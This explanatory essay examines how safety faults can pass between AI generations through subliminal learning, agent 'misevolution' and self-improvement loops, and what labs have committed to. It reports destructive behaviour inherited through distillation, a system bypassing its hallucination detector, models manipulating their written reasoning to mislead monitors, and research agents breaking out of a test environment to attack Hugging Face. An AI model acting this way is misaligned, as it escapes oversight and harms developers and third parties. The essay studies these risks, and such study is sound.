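Models that help to build their successors can pass on faults as well as abilities. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, and it rose again with later models. No test score fell, and OpenAI started looking because users complained about the model's manner and a safety researcher had noticed mentions of the creatures.

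ChatGPT often mentioned goblins because a reward meant to encourage its optional "Nerdy" personality happened to favour metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The training code applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, yet the habit spread to ordinary answers, and some of those answers became training examples for later models. GPT-5.5 began training before anyone had found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor.

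A habit of hiding mistakes could spread in the same way, and people would find it much harder to notice than a silly word.

### Traits hidden in training data

OpenAI could search its training data for goblins. But in 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass between models through data that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. The basic experiment has five steps:

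1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love owls.
2. Have it continue lists of random numbers, such as "845, 778, 982".
3. Discard any answer that contains anything but numbers.
4. Train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining answers.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the students chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Cloud and colleagues also trained teachers to behave badly in many situations, and the students picked up some of that behaviour from numbers too.

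Gisler and colleagues replaced the numbers with ordinary sentences. A teacher model with a preference for dolphins reworded sentences on other subjects, and an AI judge rejected any version that changed the meaning. Students trained on the reworded sentences chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The gain was still 18.1 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. Results were similar for eagles, but the effect was weak or uncertain for the three other animals tested.

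Dangerous habits can also pass from teacher to student. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts. They then had it write plans for safe tasks, such as producing reports, and threw out every plan that mentioned deletion or anything like it. They trained a student model on the remaining plans and tested it on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. Its first choice was a destructive action 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

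Part of that rise came from the teacher's short, decisive style. Another teacher was trained in the same style but to prefer reversible actions, and its students chose destruction 6.9% of the time. In a more realistic test, where the agent could investigate first and its commands took effect, the first teacher's student permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of its attempts, compared with 11.2% for students of the reversible teacher and 6.4% for the original model.

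Ordinary benchmarks would have missed this, because the student's scores in general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. An AI auditor that read the training data removed only one plan out of 1,200, and the students were no safer afterwards. Testing the student's behaviour on ambiguous tasks did expose the problem. When told not to delete something, the student mostly obeyed. The size of the effect was unpredictable, with rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% in three training runs.

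One explanation is that the teacher and student start with the same weights. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers moves its weights towards the teacher's, which also gives it the teacher's preference for owls. Subliminal learning would then be a problem mainly between copies of one model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction, which supports this explanation.

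In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is even more fragile. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for training by freezing a model's weights and learning a small adjustment to them. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared when the model's opening instructions differed between training and testing.

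However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer when they trained all the weights, and between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. Transfer was much weaker between unrelated models. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% of runs produced a student with a stronger preference than any comparison student, and the median gain in those runs was 35.3 points. Between the Pythia and OLMo families, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. The models were small, and the team measured the probability of a single word, so the results may not carry over to large chatbots.

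The danger therefore seems greatest when a model trains on its own output or when a company trains it on the output of a closely related model. Pretraining a new model from scratch probably gives some protection. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) also reports a method that detects and blocks the transfer of animal preferences without harming performance. But developers may not know which trait to test for, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that training on the output of a teacher with one trait can strengthen related traits in the student, sometimes more than the original trait.

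People's choices can also pass goals from one generation to the next. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* points out that companies tend to make only small changes to the documents that describe how their models should behave. If models improved every week, busy staff might keep reusing the last document, and a vastly more capable system could then be following rules written for a chatbot. Forethought expects specific, visible habits to be fairly easy to change with new training data, and broad attitudes to be harder to change.

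### Safety lost during routine updates

An agent can also become less safe as it learns to do its job better. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They tested agents that updated their weights, memory, tools or way of working, without anyone trying to make them harmful.

*Weights.* Models trained with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model sets its own programming problems, handled harmful requests less and less safely as training went on. Additional safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before Absolute Zero training.

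*Memory.* One coding agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code, but only 54.4% after it had worked through ordinary programming tasks and been given its own notes on what had succeeded. Telling it to treat the notes as reference material raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. In another test, a simulated customer-service agent behaved well for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. By round 60 its safety had fallen sharply because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings.

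Shao and colleagues tested agents that wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one. For example, a tool for unpacking archives might later receive an archive designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In about half of those cases the tool was insecure, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. The test has no before-and-after comparison, so it shows careless programming but doesn't show that the agents got worse.

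The insecure tools resemble software patches that fix one error and add another. Parnas warned that repairs never catch up if each change adds at least one new fault on average, and his warning applies to both. But an agent's faults can be harder to deal with than a program's. Nobody may notice that an agent has stopped refusing harmful requests until someone makes one, whereas a crash is obvious. A changed agent may also make the next change to itself, which a bad patch doesn't do.

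The models in this study are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are probably out of date. But the problem is likely to remain wherever an agent keeps whatever helps with its tasks and nothing checks the effect on safety.

### Selection for what the score leaves out

Suppose a self-improvement loop proposes 100 changes to an agent. Ten skip a safety check, which saves time, and 30% of these raise the agent's score. The other 90 don't affect safety, and 2% of them raise the score. On average, the loop accepts 3 changes that weaken safety and 1.8 that don't. Unsafe changes therefore make up about 63% of the accepted changes, though they were only 10% of the proposals. This can happen even if the agent has no harmful goal.

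Shao and colleagues observed something similar when they used an automatic method to improve an agent's workflow on a programming benchmark. The winning workflow wrote three answers and chose the best. This seemingly harmless change reduced the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to choose detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a request for malicious code tended to be the most dangerous.

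Developers can add a safety test to the score, but the loop may then select systems that pass the test, whether or not they are safe. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, bypassed its hallucination detector.

### The odds over fifty rounds

Even a small risk in each round adds up. If each round independently has a 99% chance of preserving some safety property, the chance that the property survives 50 rounds is:

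0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

If each round has a 1% chance of losing the property, the chance that it survives 100 rounds is about 0.37. If a test catches 90% of losses, and developers return to the previous version and try again each time, only about 0.1% of rounds lose the property unnoticed. The chance of survival over 50 rounds then rises from about 0.61 to 0.999^50, or about 0.95.

That improvement depends on the test staying reliable. In a self-improving system, the same process may also build the checker:

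| Checker | Chance that the property survives 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Catches 90% of losses and stays reliable | 95% |
| Catches 90% of losses, but has a 1% chance each round of failing for good | 87% |
| Misses every loss, because it inherits the same fault | 61% |

The last case is the most worrying. If a model judges its successor, and the change that removes a property also stops the model from detecting that the property is missing, the check gives false reassurance.

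Repeating a test helps more if it misses faults at random than if it always misses the same ones. Suppose a test has a 50% chance of detecting any existing fault each time it runs, and developers can always return to the last sound version. The system then has about a 99% chance of being sound at any given time. But if the test always detects one half of the possible faults and never detects the other half, the system has only a 78% chance of staying sound for 50 rounds. Several different tests are therefore better than one test repeated many times. Rollback requires developers to keep old weights, code and data, and to be willing to give up the gains made since.

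The 99% figure is only an illustration. Real rounds are not independent, and companies give each new model fresh safety training, which can restore a property that an earlier model lost. But selection can make a loss more likely in every round.

### Why speed could make a fault catastrophic

A flaw in today's models rarely causes a disaster, because people can usually find it and retrain the model. An inherited flaw would become catastrophic only if it went undetected in testing, persisted in later systems, and ended up in one powerful enough to do enormous harm before anyone could correct it. The experiments show that the first two can happen on a small scale, while the third depends on how capable AI becomes and how quickly.

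Ord argues that recursive self-improvement could be extremely dangerous, partly because it would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safety research, discussion within companies and society's ability to respond. OpenAI took about four months to go from first measuring the goblins to retiring the personality that caused them. If software were improving at eight times its recent rate, Davidson and Houlden's median estimate for fully automated research, it would improve as much in those four months as it would in 32 months at the recent rate.

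Bigger jumps between releases would also give people less chance to learn from systems powerful enough to cause trouble but too weak to cause a catastrophe.

Ord also worries that a single AI with goals its developers did not intend could deliberately corrupt every system after it. Such an AI might write the training data, edit the training code and review the results. Experiments on subliminal learning show that data can carry traits past a filter, but none of them involved a model trying to influence its successor. In the one test of a hidden trigger, Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to be destructive mainly after a certain phrase. Its students inherited none of this behaviour, though the teacher had learned it only weakly.

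Finally, faster progress would widen the gaps between rivals. Suppose a company is three months behind the leader. If the leader speeds up eightfold first, it will make two years of progress at the old rate in the next three months. Ord thinks this makes it more likely that one company or country will end up far ahead of everyone else. It would also give each competitor a strong reason not to stop for extra tests.

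Controls on research agents have already failed. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Kahn reports that a group of them had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Self-improvement would rely on the same kind of infrastructure and controls, though this fault wasn't inherited.

### Whether safety research can keep up

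AI can speed up safety research too. Developers may not need to know today how to control a system far more intelligent than people if each generation is reliable enough to help make the next one safe and people test every version before giving it more responsibility.

Anthropic's agents have made progress on supervising stronger models, at least in small tests. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model is aligned, meaning it acts as its developers intend. The company also says it will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard.

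Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in his September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind* that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to build defences. Kahn calls this circular, because its remedy for the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument can still hold if the defences arrive before the dangers they are meant to stop. But the order is hard to control, because automated safety research and self-improvement require very similar technology, as *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* observes. Agents also do best at research that a program can score, and no program can reliably score a model's safety.

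Testing may become harder as models improve. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to find out what it is trying to do. Pachocki warns that this is becoming less reliable, because advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning and sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. He expects progress to be increasingly limited by how far developers can trust their monitoring of models.

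### What the companies have committed to

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to sufficiently reducing the risks of any model that reaches "High" capability before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards during development. The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that it remains the foundation of the company's approach.

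One sign of OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is that new generations of models arrive five times as fast as before for several months. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this is too late, because about three years' worth of progress could happen first. The arithmetic is right if "several months" means about seven. The article also objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generation and judges its own models. It proposes stopping when an independent body finds that METR's time horizon has passed two months. This rule would be clearer, though METR already finds the best models' research abilities hard to measure.

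Anthropic uses a lower threshold, which is met when AI doubles the pace of progress, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate take one year. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that this means progress in AI capabilities as a whole, not researchers' productivity, so its staff's estimate of a fourfold rise in their own output doesn't settle whether the threshold has been met. In February, under an earlier version of the policy, it had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for AI research, but admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had reached the threshold and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

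The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires the company to publish reports on the risks of its models and provides for outside review of them. Anthropic also says it may pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, but it does not commit to doing so. According to Scientific American, Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) described this as urging a pause, which is stronger than what Anthropic wrote.

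OpenAI acknowledged in September that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Pachocki went further in his essay and wrote that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies agree on shared safety standards. He also wants governments to make the companies' frameworks mandatory, with outside auditors. TNW's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI already uses an extra 20% of computing power for safety monitoring.

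OpenAI has also tried a limited slowdown. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August, it restricted work on its Astra models after finding early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but researchers moved to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Restricting one model can therefore give safety teams more time to study it while barely reducing total AI research.
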